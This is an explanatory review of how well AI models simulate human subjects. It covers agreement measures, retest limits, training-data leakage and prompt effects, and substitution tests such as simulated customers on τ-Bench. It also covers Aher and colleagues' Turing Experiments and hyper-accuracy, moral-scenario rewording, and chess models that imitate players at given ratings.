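The highest possible κ depends on accuracy, although *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) describes κ as isolating which items a model fails, with the contribution of accuracy removed. That description holds for the zero point, since a κ of zero means the agreement expected by chance given the two accuracies. But if a person is right 40% of the time and a simulator 90% of the time, κ cannot exceed 0.14, even if the simulator misses only questions that the person also misses. A low κ for a highly accurate simulator may therefore reflect only the difference in accuracy.

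Most published values come from vision studies, where models answer as themselves rather than imitating people, so the values measure how human a model's own mistakes are. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found κ close to zero between people and networks on two kinds of altered image, although the networks agreed with one another even more than people did. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 for newer models. *More Accurate, Less Human* correlates a model's right and wrong answers with the share of people who got each item right. The correlation was 0.53 for SigLIP, a vision model that is more accurate than people on the task, and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

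Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so a simulator could match a pupil on this measure while giving a different wrong answer to every question the pupil misses. Researchers in some fields therefore compare the exact responses. In chess, move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which a model chooses the move the human player made. In education, researchers test for particular misconceptions.

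### How close could a perfect simulator get?

Real people disagree with each other, so even a perfect simulator won't match them exactly. If researchers drew two groups of 100 people from the population in the example, the groups' answers would differ by a total variation of about 0.08 on average. A simulator within 0.08 of a group that size is as close as another group of real people would be. For error consistency, the comparable benchmark is the κ between two people.

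People also answer the same question differently at different times. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 US adults took a two-hour interview and a set of surveys. When they answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer to 79.5% of the items from the General Social Survey. The latest version of the study simulates each participant with Claude Opus 5.5. Given only demographics, the model predicted 60.4% of a person's answers, hardly better than the 59.3% from always choosing the sample's most common answer. Given the person's interview and other survey answers, it predicted 72.8%.

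Researchers often divide such a score by the retest figure, which would turn 72.8% into 92% of the possible accuracy. On that scale, always guessing the most common answer would score 75%, even though it ignores the individual completely. The simulation covered about two thirds of the distance between the accuracy of that guess and the retest figure, and the simulation based on demographics covered about 5%.

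The retest figure isn't a strict maximum either. Suppose a person answers B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time, depending on their mood. Two of their own answers will agree 68% of the time, but a simulator that always predicts B will be right 80% of the time. Park and colleagues accordingly call it a benchmark. For correlations, they use a standard correction that divides the observed value by the reliability of the two sets of answers:

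r corrected = r observed / √(reliability of people × reliability of simulator)

On survey items with ordered answers, this raises the correlation between simulated and real answers from 0.64 to 0.74.

A simulator can also be too consistent. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) compares people with language models on psychological questionnaires, using Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a person's answers to related questions agree. Alpha averaged 0.87 for the models and 0.75 for people. The paper attributes the difference to sources of noise that models lack, such as inattention, passing moods and misread questions. A faithful simulation should reproduce that noise, so an alpha higher than people's counts as a mismatch.

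### Leaked answers and sensitive prompts

A model may have read the test, or the study that first used it, during training. If it has seen the answer key, it will probably do better than the person it simulates. If it has seen a paper reporting that most people make a certain error, it may repeat that error from memory, and the researchers will mistake recall for simulation.

Acquaye and colleagues accept that their maths questions are public and may be in the training data. They argue that the models had not memorised the pupils' results, because asking the models directly for success rates produced near-zero correlations. This addresses one kind of leak, but the models may still have seen the questions with their answers. Changing the numbers in a question, or using data collected after a model's training, is better protection. Most famous experiments have no such new data.

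Results can also depend on the wording of a prompt. When Acquaye and colleagues gave the pupils in one simulated class varied first names, the correlation with real grade 4 success rates rose from 0.62 to 0.72. When every pupil in a simulated grade 12 class had the same name, the correlation ranged from 0.48 for Eun to 0.77 for Inaaya. A pupil's name shouldn't affect how hard a maths question is. The researchers say they can't tell whether varied names helped because of stereotypes, a more specific prompt or something else.

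The measured match also depends on how the model gives its answers. In Chen and colleagues' survey of values, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers of 0.382 when it gave one answer for each person, and 0.046 when it stated a probability for every option. Hu and colleagues likewise found that models trained as assistants matched people better with stated percentages than with the probabilities of their answer tokens. But stated percentages only measure what a model can report about human errors. A model that can report that 45% of pupils choose B might still answer A whenever it plays a pupil.

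Temperature (T) is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's distribution before the software samples from it. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model matches the people in the four-option example exactly at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it will choose A 43% of the time, B 54%, C 3% and D 1%, and at 0 it will always choose B. Its total variation distance from people rises from 0 to 0.12 and then to 0.55, even though only the temperature has changed.

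Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a result reliable. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that rounding errors and unannounced model updates can still change the answers, and recommends testing several prompts that mean the same thing. Repeating one prompt many times doesn't correct a mismatch with human answers. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), a study of simulated security surveys, separate runs of the same model and prompt produced almost identical distributions of answers, which still differed from the human distribution.

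### Would the conclusion hold with real people?

Most people who use simulated subjects want to make a decision, and a small mismatch may not affect it. In a substitution test, researchers run the same study on simulated and real people and check whether the conclusion is the same.

How the match should be measured depends on the conclusion the simulation is meant to support. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares 11 models with people in experiments on business operations. The models often reproduced the direction of an effect, but their answers varied too little. The paper measures this mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which suits numerical answers because it reflects both how many answers would have to change to match the human ones and by how much. In some experiments, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance. A manager might safely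 use simulated subjects to learn which of two policies leads to larger orders, but not to plan for the most extreme orders.

Chen and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the group of people who hold a view most strongly, a choice companies often make. The models exaggerated the link between identity and opinion. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% among simulated Americans. As a result, the models picked the wrong group in 50–72% of cases.

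Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a substitution test on the simulated customers that developers use to evaluate AI agents. They took 18 tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a customer with an online order, and kept GPT-4o as the agent. The customers were either GPT-4o or people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers grouped the tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated the average gap between the agent's success with people and with simulated customers, weighted by wᵢ, the share of human attempts at each level:

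gap = Σ wᵢ |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulated customersᵢ|

For US participants, the gap was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent always failed with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks would appear even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones. The researchers chose those tasks because the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, and some of those failures must have been bad luck that a sixth run wouldn't repeat. Similarly, some of the agent's successes on the easiest tasks must have been good luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the gap on tasks of medium difficulty, where the agent did much worse with people than with simulated customers.

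The agent also failed in different ways with simulated customers than with human ones. It omitted or misstated required information in 31.4% of simulated conversations, compared with 12.2–23.6% across the human groups, but took unnecessary actions in 5.6%, compared with 7.6–13.3%. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each type, matched for difficulty, and judged who had caused each failure.

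| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | Human customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Seshadri and colleagues think that simulated customers follow instructions more precisely than people, who misunderstand them or carry out only part of them. A developer who tested only on simulated customers would conclude that the agent's own errors were the main problem and miss how often it fails to cope with a confused customer. The same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks also varied with the simulator, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers say it is difficult to tell whether the newer model is a more capable customer or has seen the benchmark in training.

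Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that results from simulated and real people supported opposite conclusions. They tested two algorithms that learn a user's writing preferences from the user's edits to summaries of Wikipedia articles, and rated an algorithm higher the less its users had to edit. With GPT-4o as the user, both algorithms needed only one edit to beat a version that learned nothing. With 30 people, neither that version nor one of the algorithms improved. The other algorithm did improve, but its users seemed tired and mostly just deleted sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded that the algorithms weren't worth their extra cost.

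GPT-4o was easy to learn from because it edited more, and more consistently, than people. It often rewrote summaries that were already suitable, unless the researchers first asked it whether any change was needed. Its summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. The human half of the study is weak because each version tested had only 8 to 13 users, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers also excluded 16 people who didn't edit the first summary, assuming they weren't taking the task seriously. That may be sensible when testing an algorithm, but it removes some of the carelessness that a faithful simulation of users would have to include.

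### Counting slips

Carelessness is hard to assess with the measures above, because a simulator can match only how often people slip and what their slips typically look like. Spelling mistakes are convenient to study because software can count them.

Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 AI agents into three-minute group chats of four, after which everyone had to say who was human. The researchers expanded common abbreviations and removed slang so that these didn't count as errors, then ran the messages through a spelling checker. The share of messages with a spelling mistake was about twice as high for people as for the agents. The agents' messages were more than three times as long, so the difference per word was larger still. The agents used four fairly small open models, and one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, came close to the human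 rate.

With so few people, the exact ratio isn't reliable, and a spelling checker won't catch "there" typed for "their". The rate is also easy to fake. Di Maio and colleagues mention an earlier online game, Human or Not, whose developers prompted its bots to use slang and make deliberate mistakes. Such a bot could match people's overall rate while misspelling words that people rarely get wrong. A stricter test would compare which words people and bots misspell, and how.

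## Do simulated subjects behave like the people in psychology experiments?

Psychologists have spent decades documenting how people go wrong, so simulations can be compared with the human results of their experiments. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) simulated the volunteers in four classic experiments with OpenAI's models. In three of them, the best model roughly reproduced the human results. In the fourth, volunteers had to guess quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, and most of the volunteers simulated with the newest models gave exactly the right number. The paper calls this the hyper-accuracy distortion.

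In a Turing Experiment, a language model simulates a whole sample of participants rather than one person, and the researcher compares the results with those of the original study. The prompts must not include data from that study, because the model could repeat the data. The name refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human.

### Names as participants

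A program writes a short record of one person taking part in the experiment and stops just before the person's response, which the model then supplies. In one prompt, Ms. Olson has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The prompt includes the sentence and ends with "Ms. Olson indicated that the sentence was". To simulate another participant, the program changes the name. Aher and colleagues combined Mr. and Ms. with 100 common surnames from each of five racial groups in US census data to create 1,000 simulated people. The prompts did not mention anyone's age, schooling or job.

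When the participant has a fixed set of k options, the researchers don't need to sample any text. They read off the probability that the model gives to each option c after the prompt s, and rescale:

pᵢ = P(cᵢ | s) / Z, where Z = P(c₁ | s) + … + P(cₖ | s)

The validity rate, Z, is the share of the model's responses that are usable answers. If the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.57 and "reject" 0.38, Z is 0.95 and the simulated person accepts 60% of the time (0.57/0.95). Aher and colleagues reworded each prompt until Z was close to 1 and only then looked at the results, so that they could not choose the wording that gave the outcome they wanted. A high validity rate shows only that the model answers in the right format, and another wording with an equally high rate might give different results.

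The researchers used eight models, ranked by price and claimed capability. The three cheapest were text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, followed by text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI released the last three after the first three experiments were finished, so the researchers used them only in the guessing task.

### Unfair offers, misleading sentences and electric shocks

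In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. After a rejection, neither gets anything. A responder who wants only money should accept any offer above zero, but people typically reject offers they find unfair. Responders simulated by text-davinci-002 rarely accepted $0 or $1 and almost always accepted $5 or more, which is close to what people do. With the four smaller models, the size of the offer hardly mattered. Responders simulated by text-ada-001 and text-babbage-001 nearly always accepted, those simulated by text-curie-001 nearly always refused, and about 60% of those simulated by text-davinci-001 accepted $0.

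The names affected the results too. When a simulated woman offered $2, simulated men accepted 60% of the time, but when a man offered $2, women accepted only 20% of the time. Studies of real people have found gender differences in this game, though not always the same ones. Pairs of names with a high acceptance rate at one low offer also tended to have high rates at other low offers, with correlations above 0.9. Aher and colleagues take this as support for using names to simulate different individuals. But the titles "Mr." and "Ms." alone could produce much of the correlation, in which case the differences between names would mostly reflect gender rather than individuals.

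The second experiment used garden path sentences, which are grammatical but lead readers astray. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", readers tend to assume at first that Anna is dressing the baby. Aher and colleagues compared 24 longer sentences of this kind with versions that add the missing comma. With text-davinci-002, simulated participants called the version without the comma ungrammatical more often in all 24 pairs, and the overall effect held for 24 new sentences that the researchers wrote. The comparison with people is loose because the human figures measure lasting misunderstandings of a sentence, not judgements of its grammar. The researchers also didn't ask the model to judge the sentences as itself, so the sentences may have misled the model itself, rather than the model simulating a misled reader.

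The third experiment was Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks to an actor. The shocks had 30 levels, from 15 to 450 volts, and at 300 volts the actor pounded on the wall and stopped answering questions. In the simulation, text-davinci-002 wrote what the volunteer did at each level. The program then used a second prompt to have the same model judge whether the volunteer had given the shock, and if not, inserted one of the experimenter's scripted orders to continue. The simulation ended when the volunteer had refused too many times or had clearly walked out. One simulated volunteer stopped by pressing a red button that the model had invented.

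Of the 100 simulated volunteers, 75 obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 (65%). Because Milgram tested only 40 people, his figure has an uncertainty range of about 50% to 80%, so the two results are compatible. The timing was also similar, since 23 of the 25 simulated volunteers who stopped did so after the victim began pounding on the wall.

In their conference slides, Aher and colleagues also report that people surveyed about Milgram's experiment predicted that 0–3% of volunteers would obey to the end. The simulation was much closer to the volunteers' actual behavior than to these predictions.

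Milgram's study is so famous that the model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of it. Aher and colleagues therefore wrote a new scenario, in which volunteers in a study of sleepy drivers must submerge a driver to wake them up. Again, 75 of 100 simulated volunteers kept going after the driver stopped responding. The researchers acknowledge that the new scenario still resembles Milgram's, so the model could have reproduced his result because of that resemblance.

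*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) later repeated the ultimatum game and the Milgram experiment with newer models. It dropped GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the Milgram experiment because they couldn't consistently follow the set-up, leaving GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. If researchers can report results only for models that go along with the scenario, those results may not apply to other models.

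### The melting point of aluminium

The fourth experiment was about the wisdom of crowds. In 1907 Francis Galton published an analysis of 787 guesses of an ox's weight. The median was only 9 pounds off, although the middle half of the guesses spread over 74 pounds. Aher and colleagues took five general-knowledge questions from a 2013 study of 52 people and wrote five more. They stated in the prompt that the participant could not look anything up and should make a best guess if unsure. For this task they also added the title Mx., which brought the number of names to 1,500.

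The table shows the median answer to each of the five questions with human data. The number in brackets is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers. Davinci is the largest version of GPT-3 without the later training.

| Question | Truth | People | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (180) | 206 (0) |
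| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 366 (322) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound, metres per second | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (2) | 343 (0) |

With text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, the median answer was exactly right on all ten questions and the interquartile range was zero. GPT-4's interquartile range was also zero, but its median was exactly right on only eight questions. On the other two it gave round figures, 340 metres per second for the speed of sound and 300,000,000 for the speed of light. An interquartile range of zero means that at least half of the simulated people gave the same answer. At least half of them therefore gave the correct number of chromosomes in a dog, 78, which very few people know. The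 researchers had no human data for that question or for the other four they wrote.

Real people's errors on these questions were partly systematic. The median human answer for the length of a year on Mars was 365 days, the length of a year on Earth. With text-davinci-002, the median was 366 and the interquartile range was 322, which is the difference between 365 and the correct answer, 687. This pattern would appear if many simulated people gave the Earth answer and many others gave the correct one. It is the closest match in the table to the human answers, and it disappeared in the next version of the model.

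But the models' wrong answers did not always resemble people's. Half of text-ada-001's median answers were 10, including those for the number of bones in the body and the speed of light. The base model davinci gave answers that varied too much on some questions and too little on others, and its typical answer to the Fahrenheit question was 100, a number that appears in the question.

Hyper-accuracy also appeared outside the experiment. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is, the child in the story recalled that it is 238,900 miles away, divided by 60 miles an hour to get 3,982 hours, and converted this into 166 days. Both answers are correct to the nearest whole number.

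Newer work on crowds of models has used questions that a model can't answer from memory. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from photographs, with true answers between 38 and 589. Their individual estimates contained errors, and discussing their guesses in small groups reduced the errors more than averaging did, as it does in people. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) also used estimation tasks too hard to answer by simple lookup. The models in these studies answered as themselves. Still, the jar results suggest that the answers to Aher and colleagues' questions had zero spread because the model knew them, and that models don't respond this way to every numerical question.

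### Why truthfulness training was the suspect

Aher and colleagues suspected that alignment, their term for the part of post-training that makes models more truthful, might lead a model rewarded for correct answers to keep giving them when it simulates people who don't know them. To test this, they compared davinci with text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, which presumably had progressively more of this training. The answers became more accurate and less varied from the first model to the last, which is consistent with their hypothesis.

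The comparison can't show that alignment was the cause, because OpenAI had not released the details of these models and other things may have changed between versions, including what the models knew. The trend was also uneven. On aluminium, text-davinci-001 already gave 660 with no spread. On the number of bones, it also had no spread, but the later text-davinci-002 had a wide one. The eight models also differed in size, and the smallest probably didn't know many of the answers.

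One result suggests that davinci sometimes gave wrong answers to questions it could answer. Its median for the speed of light was 438,431, and its interquartile range was 299,792,159. This range is 299 less than the true value of 299,792,458, as it would be if the upper quartile were the exact speed of light and the lower quartile were 299. In that case, at least a quarter of the simulated people gave the right answer while others were wrong by a factor of hundreds or more. But people don't make errors that large, so untrained davinci avoided hyper-accuracy without simulating human guesses well.

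A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after post-training and check its errors against people's. Hu and colleagues have come closer to this, with many more models. The total variation distance between the models' answers and people's changes as human answers go from complete agreement to an even spread over the options, falling by about 0.25 for base models and rising by about 0.10 for instruction-tuned models. This fits the suspicion about post-training, but a model that scatters its answers will match people better on any question where people scatter theirs, whether or not it captures why they disagree.

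### When one word changes the meaning

Simulated subjects can also miss things that people notice. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that this match depended on wording similar to the training text, so they changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. For example, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him".

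The researchers then asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times, with the same instructions and some example ratings. One was Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on people's responses in psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating after rewording |
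|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the beard cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48 when the purpose changed to a shave, while GPT-4o-mini's rating barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini rated both at about 3.8. Centaur did about as well as the Llama model it was built from, so its training on human responses made little difference here.

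Schröder and colleagues explain this as a limit of generalisation. Training on text should help a model respond sensibly to wording that resembles its training text, but similarly worded texts can mean opposite things. The evidence is strongest for the two GPT models. For Llama and Centaur, the correlation between each model's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios did not differ significantly from the human correlation after correction for multiple tests. However, a separate test found that rewording affected these two models' ratings differently from people's.

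The four models are also a weak basis for a general claim, because none of them writes out its reasoning before it answers. A newer model that does might well detect that "shame" has become "shave". People also disagreed a good deal about the odd new scenarios. The experiment shows more firmly that a near-perfect correlation on familiar materials can hide a large mismatch on slightly different ones.

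Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers should check a model against human responses for every new application. That would remove much of the saving from simulation, since researchers would have to recruit people anyway. They could recruit people for a few conditions of an experiment and simulate the rest, but they would then be relying on the model to generalise to the simulated conditions, and the results from the reworded scenarios cast doubt on whether it can.

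### Half of the effects missing or reversed

Aher and colleagues chose four famous experiments, and their best model reproduced three. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results from a broader test in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. They rebuilt 12 published studies, ran them on ten models and scored 45 hypotheses. Later, independent research with people had supported all 45, so a failure to reproduce one is unlikely to mean that the original finding was a fluke.

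They measured agreement about whether an effect exists with a probability alignment score. If π_h is the probability that the effect is real given the human data, and π_a is the same probability given the simulated data, then:

PAS = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

If a hypothesis has a probability of 0.95 based on the human data and 0.90 based on the simulated data, the score is 0.86. If the simulated probability is 0.10 instead, the score is 0.14. Simulated data with no evidence either way score 0.50, whatever people did. For hypotheses about the direction of an effect, a three-way version of the score also separates positive from negative effects and gives uninformative data a lower score.

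The best combination of model and prompt, GPT-5 Nano with a detailed life story for each participant, had an average score of 0.589, and the worst averaged 0.359. Scores on individual tests varied widely, with 25% above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1. Where the human study had found an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Among those in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the human size, so only roughly a quarter of the simulated effects had the right direction and were between half and twice the human size.

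The models often failed to reproduce framing effects. People tend to prefer a sure outcome when a choice is described in terms of gains, and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. The simulated participants often chose the sure outcome both times, so they were more consistent than people. The models also tended to understate students' false belief that their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are themselves. Real students rated their peers 1.71 points more comfortable than themselves on the study's scale, while the median simulated gap was 0.63.

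The human benchmark is uncertain. The original framing study found an effect of 1.05 in standard units, but three later studies or reviews found 0.31, 0.52 and 0.97 on roughly comparable scales. A simulated effect of 0.4 would be too small compared with the original but about right compared with some of the later work. But this can't explain most of the errors in size, because simulated effects were too large more often than too small.

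More detailed personas did not reliably help. Telling a model to act as a human participant slightly lowered the average score, adding age, gender and occupation raised it by 0.034, and adding a life story did not change it. Liu and colleagues found that the same change improved results for some hypotheses and worsened them for others.

Most of the ten models were small or fast versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and larger models may do better. In the operations experiments from *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Qwen-72B reproduced the findings of 7 out of 9 studies, while Qwen-7B reproduced only 3. Larger models also did better in Aher and colleagues' first three experiments, but worse in the guessing task.

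### Human-like mistakes in everyday reasoning

Models make some human mistakes without being asked to. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short problems with two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but people and models both tend to say warmer.

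People answered 71% of the problems correctly, and the kinds of problem that were hard for them were mostly hard for models too. For Gemma-4-12B, the model that matched people best, the correlation across types of problem was 0.89. Details that shouldn't matter changed both people's and models' answers. For example, 79% of people correctly said that the item on the table would get colder when it was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

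These errors were more than slips. Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group of people the same problems twice, and those who missed a problem the first time were much more likely to miss it again. But some of the errors may be reasonable readings of the text. Someone who hears that Ali turned on the stove may assume that Ali is heating the stew, because otherwise there would be little reason to mention the stove. A model that has learned how people write would make the same assumption.

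To find the source of the similarity, the researchers also studied the models' attention heads, components that pass information between the words of a text. Some heads responded mainly to details that don't affect the answer, such as whether Ali is facing a painting or a mountain. Others responded to the relation that does, such as north or south. Switching off the detail-sensitive heads reduced the similarity to people more than switching off random heads did, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads reduced it less. Switching off the detail-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so some of the lost similarity may come from general damage. Still, the results suggest that the models resemble people partly because both react to the particular content of a problem.

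The same model can therefore be too accurate about facts and human-like in everyday reasoning. Text that mentions the melting point of aluminium nearly always gives 660°C, and people rarely write down their bad guesses. To simulate Ms. Huang, a model has to give a wrong number as often as people do, even though it has learned the right one. It has no stored answer to the stew problem, so it works one out from the wording, which misleads it much as it misleads people. The decision to reject an unfair $2 has no correct answer for truthfulness training to push the model towards.

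If this account is right, the shared errors should disappear as models reason better, and to some extent they already have. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the everyday problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, and both matched people less closely than weaker models did because they avoided mistakes that people often make. Studdiford and Lupyan asked every model to answer as itself, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.2 could make those mistakes when asked to play an ordinary person. A model that no longer makes an error itself can reproduce it only by portraying someone who does, and the newest models failed to do this on the guessing task.

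## Can models play chess at the strength of a given human rating?

In chess, a user can ask for a level of skill as a number. Chess organisations and websites give each player an Elo rating, which rises after wins and falls after losses. The gap between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating R′, the player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

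E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

A player rated 400 points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91, which means about 91 points from 100 games. With a 200-point lead, the expected score is 0.76. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players who produced it. Most of this research uses games from Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating in 2020 was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 1500 on another site may be stronger or weaker than a Lichess 1500.

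McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, explain why chess suits the study of human skill. Computers play better than any person, so a lack of skill need not stop a machine from matching a human player. Websites record every move, position and clock time for players ranging from total amateurs to the world champion. One such archive, from Lichess, holds 7.95 billion games and is the starting point for *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a chess model that follows written descriptions of a playing style.

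Engines, the programs that play chess by searching through possible continuations, can also grade every human move. They score a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Lichess converts a score of c into a chance of winning:

win % = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)) − 1)

Losing a knight (about 300 centipawns) lowers a player's win probability from 50% to 25% in a level position, but only from 98% to 93% if the player was already 1,000 centipawns ahead. Lichess calls a drop of 30 points a blunder, 20 a mistake and 10 an inaccuracy, while McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count any drop of 10 points or more as a blunder. Blunder rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

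Researchers can check whether a simulated 1100-rated player wins as often as a real one and whether it plays the same moves, including the bad ones. Weakened chess engines win as often as real players of a given rating, but they don't play the same moves.

### Weak engines make the wrong mistakes

Websites weaken engines to give ordinary people a chance against them, usually by limiting how many moves ahead the engine can search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of the chess engine Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15. Each version had to predict the moves in games between two players from the same 100-point rating band, with nine bands from 1100 to 1900. The researchers left out the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

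The Stockfish versions chose the human's move 33–41% of the time. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every rating. The strongest version is therefore the best one for predicting a 1100-rated player's moves, even though it plays far better than that player.

Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, can be weakened by using a copy saved early in its training. One such copy matched 40% of human moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Weakening Leela this way makes it win less often, but doesn't tailor its moves to players of a particular rating.

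A cruder method is to replace some of a strong engine's moves with random legal ones until its rating falls to the target. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and 40% of players rated 1100 fall into the same trap. An engine that moves at random one time in five would fall into the trap less than 1% of the time. Its rating might be right, but it would rarely make the mistake that real players make, and on other moves it would give away its queen.

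Players notice this kind of error. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) quotes a player rated 1139 who had played against the paper's chess model and compared it with the weakened Stockfish on Lichess. The player said this version of Stockfish sometimes made bizarre and even catastrophic moves. A novice might miss an obvious fork, the player wrote, but "would never give up their queen for no reason".

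### Predicting the human's move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia from the same kind of neural network as Leela, but trained it on human games, so it predicts the move a person would play rather than the move most likely to win. They trained nine networks, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Maia does not search ahead, because searching made its predictions 5–10 percentage points less accurate.

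Each network predicted moves most accurately for players rated near those it was trained on. The one trained on players in the 1100s reached its highest accuracy, 50.8%, on players in the 1200s, and the one trained on players in the 1900s reached its highest, 52.9%, on that same group. All nine were more accurate than any version of Stockfish or Leela across the rating range they were trained on. They also predicted large errors better than Leela did, though every model predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones.

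The 1100 and 1900 networks still chose the same move in 65% of positions. Many positions have an obvious move, such as recapturing a piece, that players of any strength will find. A model can therefore match a large share of a weak player's moves without reproducing what makes the player weak.

Because the nine networks are separate, their predictions can change erratically from one rating to the next. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2* that Maia might predict a good move at one level, a terrible one at the next and a good one again at the level after that, whereas people improve steadily. Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It was trained on 169 million games, including many between players of very different strength, which were excluded from the original Maia's training data.

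Tang and colleagues found that the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily as they raised the player's rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and about 1% for the original Maia. Even a tiny dip between two neighbouring rating bands counts as a failure, so Maia-2 isn't necessarily erratic in the other positions. Changing the player's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in up to 6%.

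Zhang and colleagues built a model called Allie that treats a game as a sequence of moves and predicts the next one, as a language model predicts the next word. They wanted to put each player's rating at the start of the sequence. A separate token for every rating from 500 to 3000 would have appeared in too few games, and the model would have had no built-in way to know that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. So Allie learns only two rating tokens, a weak one for 500 and a strong one for 3000, and mixes their numerical representations for a player rated k:

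e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.6, so the token is a mix of 60% weak and 40% strong. Allie starts from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. It was trained on 91 million fast games, with roughly equal numbers from each 100-point rating band. It also predicts how long a person would think before moving and when they would resign. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human did, and almost never when the human played on.

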